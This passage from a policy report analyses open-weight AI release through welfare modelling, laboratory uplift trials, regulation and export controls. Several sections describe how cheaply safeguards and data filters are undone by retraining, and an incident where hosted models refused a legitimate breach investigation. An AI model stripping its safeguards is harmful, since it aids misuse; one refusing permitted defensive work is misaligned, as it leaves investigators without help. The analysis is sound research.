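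Substitutes appeared before the 264 days were over. Students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that doing so was feasible. A student in Munich also replicated GPT-2 but decided not to publish the result. By November, OpenAI had concluded that secrecy would no longer work because motivated people could reproduce its results.

This history illustrates the race in Commey's formula but doesn't test it. GPT-2 raised concerns about fake news and spam, which no patch can fix, so it is hard to say when defenders would have finished deploying their defenses. The risk also turned out to be small enough that a failed window would have done little harm.

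### Ranking the four policies

In Commey's full model, with all inputs at the baseline, the best policy is a defender-first window of 1.72 years. Splitting each policy's welfare into its parts, using his formulas, shows why:

| Policy | Other benefits | Harm from the gap | Opportunistic misuse | One-off loss and cost of delay | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window | 0.75 | 1.04 | 0.40 | 0.38 | −1.07 |
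| Open weights with safeguards | 0.97 | 1.03 | 0.67 | 0.38 | −1.11 |
| Controlled access | 0.23 | 1.62 | 0.07 | 0 | −1.46 |
| Open weights, minimally restricted | 1.14 | 0.81 | 1.77 | 0.52 | −1.96 |

The window beats immediate safeguarded release because it postpones opportunistic misuse and the one-off loss, and the high discount rate makes postponement valuable. It is no better at limiting harm from the gap. At a discount rate of 0.05, with nothing else changed, immediate safeguarded release beats every window of up to two years, the longest Commey allows. He warns against treating the 1.72-year window as a recommendation because it is so close to that limit.

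The head start contributes so little partly because the baseline assumes that all defenders can use open weights as soon as they are public, whereas the selected defenders need almost five months. This assumption favors immediate release, so Commey also tests delays of up to nine months between publication and effective use. With these delays, immediate safeguarded release does better than the window only if defenders start using the weights effectively sooner than sophisticated adversaries do.

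Safeguards help in the baseline even though sophisticated adversaries can remove them. They prevent 0.38 units of opportunistic misuse a year and reduce defenders' protection by about 0.08 units. If opportunistic misuse were very low, safeguards would prevent little, and the minimally restricted release would be better.

### The 2,048 combinations

Commey varied thirteen inputs together to find how often each policy is best, which a single baseline can't show. He spread 2,048 combinations evenly over a chosen range for each input and found the best policy for each one. Then he repeated this with narrower and wider ranges.

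| Best policy | Share with the main ranges | Share with wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Open weights, minimally restricted | 6.8% | 10.6% |

With the narrower ranges, controlled access wins only 7.7% of the time, so its share can more than quadruple without any new evidence about the world. Sorting the main combinations by one input at a time shows which inputs matter most to it:

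| Input | Controlled access wins, lowest quarter of the range | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic misuse | 2.5% | 38.2% |
| Size of release's other benefits | 31.5% | 6.5% |
| One-off loss from controlled access, such as a compromised provider | 25.8% | 12.7% |
| Adversaries' substitution rate relative to defenders' | 25.3% | 12.9% |

The substitution rates, which give the paper its title, affect the ranking less than opportunistic misuse or the everyday benefits of openness do. The share for safeguarded open weights rises from 26.8% when the value of wide participation is in the lowest quarter of its range to 60.4% when it is in the highest.

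The 43.6% figure is a share of the combinations tested, and Commey says that such shares describe his design and should not be read as probabilities. It therefore doesn't give the probability that safeguarded release is the best policy. Every combination counts equally, including those with an opportunistic-misuse cost of 0.1 a year and those with 1.4, but nobody has shown that these are equally likely. Narrow and large wins also count equally. The window won 642 combinations, but 118 of those wins were by less than 0.01 units of welfare, which is far too little to base a policy on.

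### Assumptions that affect the ranking

Commey assumes that adversaries and defenders wait independently of each other. But when a rival publishes its weights, both groups can get them on the same day. The earlier split put rivals' releases at a rate of 0.70 a year and theft at 0.25. At those rates, adversaries under controlled access have the capability to themselves for an average of 0.18 discounted years if each release supplies both groups at once, compared with 0.45 if the waits are independent. Controlled access then scores −1.35 instead of −1.46, which closes about a third of its gap with safeguarded release. The increases of 39 and 50 points don't change, because they depend only on each group's own rate.

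The constant rates also fit poorly when a model is far ahead of its rivals, because it probably has no equal for some months. If adversaries had to wait exactly four months, the baseline chance of a successful one-year window would be 57%, compared with 45% under a constant rate with the same average wait. Commey's formula may therefore underestimate the chance that a short window succeeds for a model with a clear lead.

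In Commey's model, a group either has an adequate substitute or cannot use the capability at all. In practice, a weaker AI model might find flaws well but fail to carry out an attack, so the substitution rate depends on what the analyst counts as adequate. Suppose the best open model is adequate once it reaches the withheld model's level, which takes four to seven months on average, and both groups can use it immediately. Both rates would then be between 1.7 and 3 a year, far above Commey's baseline. Withholding would delay neither group for long, and after a year a release would have added only 5 to 18 percentage points to either group's chance of access. If only a model with the very latest skills is adequate, the rates could be much lower than the baseline, and a release would add far more. Nobody has measured either group's rate for any capability.

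Commey always ranks the policies in the same order on their other benefits, with minimally restricted weights first and controlled access last. He varies the size of these benefits by multiplying every policy's lead over controlled access by the same factor, so no combination represents a world in which hospitals and small companies get more from a well-run service than from weights they have to maintain themselves. In his main ranges, the lead is never less than 40% of its baseline size. If the lead disappeared and everything else stayed at the baseline, controlled access would be the best policy, at −1.46, ahead of −1.57 for the best window and −1.85 for immediate safeguarded release. Someone who sees little everyday value in open weights could therefore accept both of Commey's substitution rates and still prefer to withhold the model.

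## What has been measured of the harm and protection that open weights add?

The inputs to Commey's welfare model are illustrative, and nobody can yet replace them with estimates. A few studies come close to measuring some of them by testing how much AI helps a beginner in a laboratory, how dangerous an open model becomes when experts alter it, and how cheaply people can undo safeguards. The evidence on harm and protection outside the laboratory consists mostly of individual cases.

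### Novices in a biology laboratory

An opportunistic attacker has few skills and no substitute for the model, so the harm from a release depends partly on how much the model lets such a person do. For biology, the best evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomized trial of 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience. Of these, 77 were given AI models as well as the internet, and 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles.

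In the AI group, 4 people (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 (6.6%) in the internet group. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

The trial couldn't settle the question because almost everyone failed. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it, and the experts and skilled forecasters they surveyed expected 12% and 27%. If only 6.6% succeed without AI, a trial would need about 320 people per group, by a standard calculation, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, which is four times as many as took part.

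The partial results favour AI. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices could do a task with the internet alone, about 28% could do it with AI, but the data are consistent with anything from 15% to 52%.

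Novices seem to gain much more from AI on computer-based tasks than in the laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The laboratory trial used different tasks, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that many people still fail at the bench after a model has told them what to do. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells. Estimates of a model's usefulness to attackers that rely on its test scores will probably overstate what a novice can do with it.

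A real attempt would be harder than the trial in one respect, because Hong and colleagues supplied a stocked laboratory and nobody had to obtain materials or combine the steps into a single project. However, the AI models date from mid-2025, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

The participants used closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without the filters that block dangerous requests, which is close to using an open model with its safeguards removed. The newest OpenAI model in the trial, GPT-5, was added for the last two weeks. By April 2026, the open model Kimi K2.6 scored higher than GPT-5 on Epoch AI's general index, so the trial gives a rough idea of what open weights could do for novices by the spring of 2026. There seems to be no comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models.

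### What one open model added

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to estimate the most harm a capable attacker could do with it. Earlier open releases had usually come with tests of whether the published model refused dangerous requests, which reveals little about a model that anyone can alter. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore trained versions of the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing and to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but who could not train such a model from scratch.

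In biology, the altered model did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own tests, where it scored one point higher. It did about as well as o3 on tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" threshold, the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI was already treating a newer closed system, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

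The altered gpt-oss model also performed worse than o3 at hacking, and the extra training hardly helped. Without hints, all the models failed completely on simulated networks. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High capability in either area, even after this training.

The comparison with other open models matters more for marginal risk, because an attacker could already download those. The altered model was generally the strongest open model in biology, and it beat DeepSeek R1 by three to five points on SecureBio's tests. But Wallace and colleagues gave only their own model the extra training, which makes its advantage look too large. Another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss as released, without web search, on most of the biology tests. The release therefore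 seems to have added at most a few points.

A few points on a test can't be converted into expected harm. Most of the tests use harmless questions as stand-ins for the difficult steps of an attack. OpenAI was also assessing a model that it wanted to release, though SecureBio's results are a partial check on that conflict of interest.

Small additions can accumulate over a series of releases, so Wallace and colleagues recommend judging a model's absolute capability as well as what it adds. In Commey's model, each release would also give adversaries a better substitute and so weaken the case for withholding the next model.

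The two studies assume very different attackers. Zhang argues that misuse tests too often leave the attacker undefined, and proposes describing attackers by six attributes, including technical skill, money and time. In those terms, the laboratory trial covers people with no expertise and eight weeks, while the gpt-oss study covers experts with a large budget. Neither covers a novice who downloads a model that an expert has already altered. Tse and colleagues point out that one altered copy can reach many people, so this third case may be the most common.

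### How long safeguards last

Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries can remove an open model's safeguards, and the evidence supports this assumption. Casper and colleagues conclude that developers can at best make removal burdensome. Some developers try to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model, but *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small amount of further training restores it.

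Keeping dangerous material out of the training data protects a model against retraining better than adding safeguards at the end. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with 6.9 billion weights after removing 8% to 9% of the documents. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The resulting models knew much less about dangerous biology and showed no loss in other subjects. They also withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models with safeguards added at the end. But they could still use dangerous information that a user gave them, and none of the tested defences withstood a combination of attacks.

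A very small cost can still be small after a tenfold increase. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that undoing this filter would take less than $100 of computing time, assuming the attacker has suitable data and knows how to train a model.

In their own experiments, published in October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Biologists use such models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein, and developers usually publish the weights. The researchers trained models of different sizes with and without proteins from viruses. From the smallest size to the largest, the models trained without viral proteins improved only 36% as much as the others at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99%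 as much for other proteins.

Most of the loss concerned a single family of viruses, and it did not last. Restoring the lost abilities cost more for larger models, but even for the largest, with 3 billion weights, it took at most about $80 of computing time. That amount will deter hardly anyone, so the main obstacle is the need for data and expertise, and nobody has estimated what those cost.

Filtering training data doesn't always have a visible effect. OpenAI had reduced the amount of biology data in gpt-oss's training, yet Wallace and colleagues found that the model did as well on biology tests as a similar OpenAI model without that reduction. Casper and colleagues think filtering works best when it removes a whole technical field, and less well for narrow topics or for a model's general tendency to comply. It is unclear how useful filtering would be for hacking, because attackers and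 defenders need much of the same knowledge, so an effective filter could also make the model less useful to defenders.

Maiwald and colleagues describe another approach that might avoid this problem. During training, the developer confines the dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model that it can later remove. The developer could then give the full model to trusted defenders and publish the weights of the reduced one, so the defenders would keep their advantage.

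These methods are hard to compare because researchers have tested them in different ways. *TamperBench* (2026) is an attempt at a common standard that applies nine kinds of attack to 21 open models. Until developers routinely use something like it, one safeguard may look stronger than another only because it was tested against weaker attacks.

All of this concerns people who set out to remove safeguards. In Commey's model, safeguards help by preventing misuse by casual attackers, who don't try to remove them. He assumes that safeguards prevent 62% of this opportunistic misuse, but no study has measured the true share. With his other baseline numbers unchanged, immediate release with safeguards beats controlled access only if the safeguards prevent more than about 42% of such misuse.

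Getting an open-weight model that doesn't refuse harmful requests may take little effort. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under a search term for versions that no longer refuse requests. Someone who downloads one of these doesn't need to remove the safeguards themselves. But a listing isn't evidence that anyone uses the model for harm, and many casual attackers may never search for one.

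### Recorded harm

The clearest documented harm from open weights is synthetic child sexual abuse imagery. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making it. Casper and colleagues say the same, citing sources that include the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that works to remove such material from the internet.

This crime requires much less of the offender than a biological attack, because the model's output is itself the harmful material. A biological attacker with good instructions still has to succeed in a laboratory, where most novices failed. The two areas therefore need separate values for opportunistic misuse.

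The finding shows that opportunistic misuse of open weights is real and serious, but it only ranks the tools. It doesn't show how many offenders or images there were, or how many offenders would have found another tool without the open models. Commey's model can't put a yearly cost on the harm without those numbers.

For text models, there is more evidence of preparation for harm than of harm itself. Casper and colleagues mention open models that people have trained specifically for malicious tasks, but we can't tell from a model's existence what its users achieved with it.

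Counting reported incidents wouldn't give a fair comparison between open and closed models, because the developer of an open model might never find out about misuse. CBS News reports that Anthropic discovered that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and that it banned and reported the accounts.

Suppose people misuse closed models 100 times a year and open models 200 times. If providers detect 30% of the closed-model cases and outsiders detect 2% of the open-model cases, the public record will contain 30 incidents with closed models and 4 with open ones. The closed models will look more than seven times as dangerous, although people misuse the open ones twice as often.

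It can also take time to learn what kind of model an attacker used. When Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 attack, it didn't know whether the attacker had used an open or a closed model. Commey notes that OpenAI later traced the intrusion mainly to one of its own internal research models, running with reduced safeguards. The attack therefore doesn't count as harm from open weights, though Hugging Face's response to it is the best-known case of open weights providing protection.

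### How Hugging Face investigated the attack

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attacker got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread to several internal systems over a weekend. Investigators needed to work out from a record of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions which credentials had been touched, and which actions had done damage and which were decoys.

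Hugging Face first tried leading AI models through commercial APIs. The attack record contained real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face didn't name the models, but CBS News identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable.

The investigators then ran GLM-5.2, Z.AI's open model, on the company's own machines, which kept the attack data, including stolen credentials, inside the company. Hugging Face says its AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Fortune (2026) wrote that the model had also helped to detect the attack, but Hugging Face credits it only with the later analysis. The case is therefore evidence that an open model can speed up an investigation, but not that it stopped an attack.

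It also shows that a user can have access to a service without having access to a capability. Hugging Face could use some of the best closed models, but not for this task. In Commey's terms, the company lacked an adequate substitute until it turned to GLM-5.2, which had come out only a month earlier.

One blocked investigation doesn't tell us how often this happens. Even if Hugging Face were a random example of a company under attack, one refusal in one case would be consistent with any refusal rate from 2.5% to 100%, at 95% confidence. It isn't a random example, because the refusal attracted attention for being surprising, and a company whose hosted model worked as expected would have had little reason to announce it.

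The case also does not show how much difference GLM-5.2 made. Measuring that would require giving the same record to a hosted model without the block, a weaker open model and a team without AI. The comparison with "days" is Hugging Face's own estimate, and the company's business is distributing open models.

Finally, the investigators needed a capable model that would accept the data, but it did not have to be publicly released. Commey suggests that critical organisations could keep a vetted private copy of a model, or that providers could offer an emergency mode to identified investigators. Hugging Face says the incident is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advises defenders to have a model ready on their own machines before they need it.

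### What nobody has measured

The main unknowns in Commey's model all seem measurable in principle, though some would be much harder to study than others.

| Unknown | Study that would measure it |
|---|---|
| How long sophisticated adversaries wait for a substitute | Timed exercises in which teams with set skills and budgets look for one, checked against dates from criminal investigations |
| How long defenders wait for a substitute | A panel of hospitals, small companies and software maintainers that attempt the same task every few months with whatever AI they can get |
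| How long defenders take to turn access into working protection | Dated records from a defender-first programme, from first access to users' installation of the patch |
| How many attackers act only because access is easy | Police and hotline records of the tools that offenders used, before and after a major release |
| What attack costs relative to defence | Trials in which attackers and defenders of the same software get the same model and equal budgets |
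| How often hosted models refuse legitimate defensive work | Trials in which investigators give the same attack records to hosted and self-hosted models |

The trial of refusals would be among the easiest to run. About 100 separate cases would be enough to estimate the refusal rate to within 10 percentage points. Researchers should also record how long it takes to get a provider to lift a block, because a refusal that lasts ten minutes does much less damage than one that lasts a weekend.

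The panel of defenders would have to include those still waiting for an adequate model. Suppose three of five organisations get one after three, six and nine months, and the other two still have none after a year. A survey of current users alone would find an average wait of six months. But the five organisations waited a combined 42 months for three successes. If organisations get models at a constant rate, that implies an average wait of 14 months, more than twice what the survey would find.

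Deployment records matter most for assessing a defender-first window. Commey notes that without them, nobody can tell whether privileged access gave defenders a real head start or protected no one. The records should also cover organisations that gave up, because the time a programme's most successful members took is a poor guide to how long others will need.

The prices that AISI published for attack and defence cover only the use of the models. They leave out staff costs on both sides, the attacker's cost of reaching a target, and the defender's cost of repairing it. A paired trial would have to include at least the staff costs and run long enough for defenders to install what they had built.

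Attackers who act only because access is easy are harder to count. A rise in cases after a release could have other causes, such as better detection, so researchers would need to compare it with the trend in a similar crime that the new model doesn't help with. Investigators would also have to record which tool each offender used, and many offenders are never caught.

The wait for a substitute may be hardest to measure for sophisticated adversaries, because state agencies and criminal groups hide what they have. A research team could imitate such an adversary by trying to build or buy a substitute, but it couldn't steal one, so its result would overstate the wait for any adversary whose fastest route is theft.

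## What can one government's restriction achieve?

A developer decides whether to publish its model's weights by comparing what it would gain with what it would lose, and a law can change either. But a government can bind only the developers in its jurisdiction, so an attacker can still download models released elsewhere.

### A threshold and a penalty

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) studies a law that rewards openness. A regulator first sets how open an AI model must be to count as open source and what a developer must pay if its model falls short. The developer and a specialist company then agree how to divide the revenue, the developer chooses how open to make its model, and the specialist adapts it to a particular use.

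Openness, ω, runs from 0 for a closed model to 1 for one with every component public and no restrictions on use. The regulator sets the threshold θ and the cost p, which can represent the expense of duties that open models escape. The AI model starts at performance α₀, and the specialist improves it to α₁. The developer's payoff is

U = (εω + δ(1 − ω))α₁ − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω) − p

where the developer pays p only if ω is below θ. Here δ is its share of the revenue from a closed model, and ε is the value of the reputation it earns from an open one. The second term is the cost of documenting the model and making it safe to release, and the third is the cost of hosting it. A more open model is cheaper to adapt, so the specialist's best choice is

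α₁ = α₀ + ω(1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω)/2

A developer that would otherwise stay closed meets the threshold only if

p ≥ θ × (α₀ + (δ − ε − c)α₁)

The bracket is what each unit of openness costs the developer: the work of releasing the model, plus the revenue it gives up, minus the gain in reputation and the savings on hosting. (The formula slightly overstates the cost, because it ignores that the specialist improves the model only if the developer opens it.)

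The next table shows solutions to the payoff equations for α₀ = 1, ε = 0.1 and c = 0.01, one of the paper's cases, with the closed revenue divided equally.

| Threshold | Cost of falling short | Developer's choice | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Closed | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | Closed | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | Opens to 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | Closed | 0.19 | 0.50 |
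| 0.6 | 0.6 | Withdraws the model | 0 | 0 |

In the second and fourth rows, the law costs the developer money and changes nothing else. In the third row the law works, but the developer loses 0.25 and the specialist gains only 0.12, so the case for the law depends on benefits to users, which the payoffs don't include. The specialist's payoff stays at 0.50 in the closed rows only because the table fixes the division of revenue. When Qiu and colleagues let the two companies renegotiate, the developer takes a larger share, and the specialist loses as well.

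A law can make both companies better off when the AI model is weak. With α₀ at 0.1 and no law, Qiu and colleagues find that the developer stays closed and each company earns a little under 0.05. If a law sets a threshold of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.05 for falling short, and the developer's share is 80%, the developer opens and earns 0.061, while the specialist earns 0.104. The penalty makes the developer's promise to open believable. Without the law, a developer with an 80% share would have earned 0.079 by staying closed, so the companies couldn't have made this deal.

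The same penalty has much less influence on a strong model. With an equal split and a threshold of 0.2, opening a model takes a penalty of 0.003 at α₀ = 0.1, 0.25 at α₀ = 1 and about 1.4 at α₀ = 5. Qiu and colleagues therefore suggest adjusting the penalty to the model's performance. They acknowledge that their analysis leaves out safety risks, so it can help a regulator that already wants more openness, but it can't help a regulator decide whether more openness is desirable.

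### The European exemption

The European Union's AI Act uses this kind of incentive. It exempts open-source models from some disclosure and documentation requirements, so p is the cost of the paperwork a closed developer must do. But as Qiu and colleagues note, a developer can't use the exemption for an open-source product it makes money from. That excludes some of the companies with the best commercial reasons to publish. A model with a licence like Kimi K3's would probably not qualify either, because the licence restricts commercial hosting.

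The Act also withholds the exemption from models with "systemic risk", and it presumes such risk in any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. The developer of such a model has the same duties whether or not it publishes the weights, so p no longer affects its decision. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites estimates that the largest Chinese training runs had reached about 2 × 10²⁵ operations by October 2026. The exemption can therefore encourage developers to release small and medium-sized models, but it gives frontier developers hardly any reason to publish.

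Governments also define open source differently. Under Singapore's framework, developers are expected to supply everything needed to retrain the model, including the data. This is a high threshold in the game, and the table shows how such a threshold can lead a developer to keep its model closed when it would have opened it under a lower one.

### When other countries publish

A restriction counters the incentive to publish weights by penalizing publication. If the penalty is large enough, domestic developers stop publishing them. How long that delays an attacker depends on what developers in other countries release.

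Suppose, using invented numbers, that attackers obtain a substitute at a rate of 1.0 a year from domestic releases, 1.5 from foreign releases and 0.5 from other routes, such as theft and distillation. The total rate is 3.0 a year, so the average wait is four months.

| Who bans publication | Combined rate, per year | Average wait | Attackers still waiting after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3.0 | 4 months | 5% |
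| The home country | 2.0 | 6 months | 14% |
| The foreign country | 1.5 | 8 months | 22% |
| Both | 0.5 | 24 months | 61% |

The home country's ban adds two months if the foreign country allows publication and 16 months if it doesn't, so the ban's value depends mostly on the foreign country's decision.

This gives both governments a reason to wait for each other. Suppose each considers a ban worthwhile only if it adds more than ten months of delay. Neither would act alone, because a ban by the home country alone would add only two months, and one by the foreign country alone only four. But if both had bans, neither would lift its own, because that would shorten the delay by 16 months for the home country or 18 for the foreign one. Both countries allowing publication and both banning it are therefore Nash equilibria, much like racing and pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. An agreement could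 move them from publishing to banning, but it would need a way to verify that neither government was letting its developers publish.

The example keeps foreign releases at the same rate after the domestic ban. If foreign developers publish more to win users that domestic developers have lost, and their rate rises from 1.5 to 2.0, the ban extends the wait from 4 months to only 4.8. If their rate instead falls to 1.2 because they had been building on domestic releases, the wait becomes about 7 months. Nobody has measured either reaction.

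A ban on using foreign models, by contrast, closes the foreign route only to the companies and hospitals that obey it. If their rates are the same as the attackers', their average wait rises from four months to eight. Criminals will ignore the ban and still wait four months. The ban is therefore counterproductive as a way to limit misuse, although a government may have other reasons for it, such as fear of hidden flaws in foreign models.

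### American policy

The US government has so far put formal controls on closed models but not on published weights. In January 2025, the Biden administration introduced export controls on the weights of certain closed models, according to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, it said that open models had "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards, according to Rogin and Frankel in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*.

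On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). The government soon lifted the restrictions (*Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, The American Conservative).

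In July, Kimi K3 drew attention to Chinese open models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could impose sanctions on the companies that release them. The year before, the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese developers on its Entity List, which would in effect have required American companies to get a licence to use their models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports both.

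Microsoft's open letter of 24 July came four days after reports of a renewed push to ban Chinese models. It asks the government to avoid premature restrictions on downloadable models and doesn't mention China. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, none of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, so under a restriction many of them would have lost customers or suppliers, but none would have lost a lead. Willison (2026) records in *Open letters about AI development* that OpenAI, which does sell such access, signed later.

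Amodei replied that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open models. According to SiliconANGLE, he instead wanted export controls on powerful chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and safety tests for every sufficiently powerful model, open or closed. His greatest concern was that an authoritarian government might use AI for military superiority or repression. In the text Anthropic published, he says that whether weights are open is irrelevant to that danger, since the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army. This is a good argument against treating a ban on open weights as a defence against the Chinese state, but it doesn't apply to criminals, who can't train such a model and depend on what others publish.

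In August, most US officials agreed that the spread of Chinese open models was a threat, but Rogin and Frankel found no agreement on how to respond. Some officials wanted to restrict American companies' access to the models. Ro Khanna, the top Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, wanted the United States to produce better open models of its own. American developers remained free to publish weights, and Meta and Amazon did so in October and December.

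### Chinese policy

China's president, Xi Jinping, called for open source and sharing in a speech on 17 July 2026. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) points out that Xi also asked for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster thinks the government hasn't decided how to balance the two, although many people took the speech as a decision in favour of open weights. Nine days before the speech, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models (CNAS, 2026). The options went as far as barring public release.

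On 16 October, the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. ChinaTalk explains that a company would need a licence to export the weights or other core technology of an AI model that meets any one of three conditions:

- It took at least 10²⁶ operations to train.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, or weights.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety.

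No published Chinese model was thought to meet the first condition in October, but four, including Kimi K3, met the second. The third condition is vague because the draft doesn't specify which rankings count.

The draft's exceptions seem to make it much less strict. The ministry's spokesperson, quoted in Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, said that the controls would not cover technology already in the public domain, and that open-source development would qualify for automatic licences, which let a company proceed with an export once it has registered it. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that access through an API is also exempt. But The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that installing a covered model on foreign machines would count as an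 export. A Chinese company could therefore serve foreign customers from home, though it would need permission to give them the weights.

If the ministry grants every automatic licence, the foreign release rate in the example stays close to 1.5. If it uses registration to stop the strongest models, the rate could fall towards zero, and attackers' average wait would double from four months to eight, even without an American law. Because the draft allows both outcomes, it is a poor basis for predicting the open-weight lag. In an October article, *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, CNAS saw the draft as a sign of a potential shift away from openness.

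Companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies. The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. Five days later, Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) still described both the list of technologies and the activities companies must register as unsettled. The draft would also ban exports of AI tools that write malicious code for attacks on critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems.

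Developers changed their behaviour before the rules were final. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) reported in November that Tencent had removed some hacking abilities from its Hy4 model before release, and that Moonshot had done something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba kept the weights of its newest flagship private that month. It also had commercial reasons to do so, so the draft rules may not have been decisive.

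The exemption for published technology could have the opposite effect, because, as ChinaTalk notes, it encourages developers to release large models before the rules take effect. The company in the earlier example, whose closed profit starts at 10 and falls by 2 each period, would normally publish in the fifth period. If the government announces in the first period that publication will be illegal from the third, the company can publish in the second and get 30, or keep the model closed and earn about 18 before sales run out. It therefore publishes three periods earlier than planned. A government that announces a ban in advance may thus cause the releases it wants to prevent. Automatic licences weaken this effect, as long as developers trust that they will get them.

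### What each proposal would change

A capability trigger makes the rules depend on what each model can do. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of release, with risk assessments and demonstrated safety determining how open each release is. In Commey's terms, this would reduce opportunistic misuse and the one-off loss from dangerous releases, while users of harmless models would keep the other benefits. In the national example, the trigger would reduce the domestic rate to zero only for the dangerous skill.

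Choosing the trigger for a restriction is difficult. Officials can easily check a model's size or training compute, but similar abilities can take very different amounts of compute, and a developer can avoid a limit of 2 trillion parameters by training a model with 1.9 trillion. Tests of dangerous skills measure the risk more directly, but they take time and can miss skills an expert could bring out by retraining the model. If only one country applies the trigger, attackers can still get the skill from foreign releases, so their wait rises to six months instead of 24.

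Export controls on chips can affect the rate of foreign releases, which a domestic ban can't. In the example, they would have to cut foreign releases by two-thirds, from 1.5 a year to 0.5, to achieve the same six-month wait as a domestic ban, but domestic open models would stay available. So large an effect is doubtful, since Chinese developers have matched older frontier models with much less compute. The American Conservative adds that one strong Chinese model from June was reportedly trained on Chinese chips, and that restrictions give competitors a reason to become self-sufficient.

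Chip controls also conflict with open releases at home. NTIA warned in 2024 that foreign developers could learn from American open models, which could undercut the controls. A country without enough chips to train a model may still have enough to run one. Controls on hosted services avoid this problem because the provider keeps the weights, but they don't affect models that are already public. They can also cut off lawful customers along with the intended targets, as the June order did.

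In *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes giving leading American developers the antitrust protection they want in order to cooperate against security threats and distillation. In return, they would promise to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. The main variable here is the release date. In the example of the company with falling profits, publishing in the third period instead of the fifth costs the company 3.9, so the legal protection would have to be worth at least that much.

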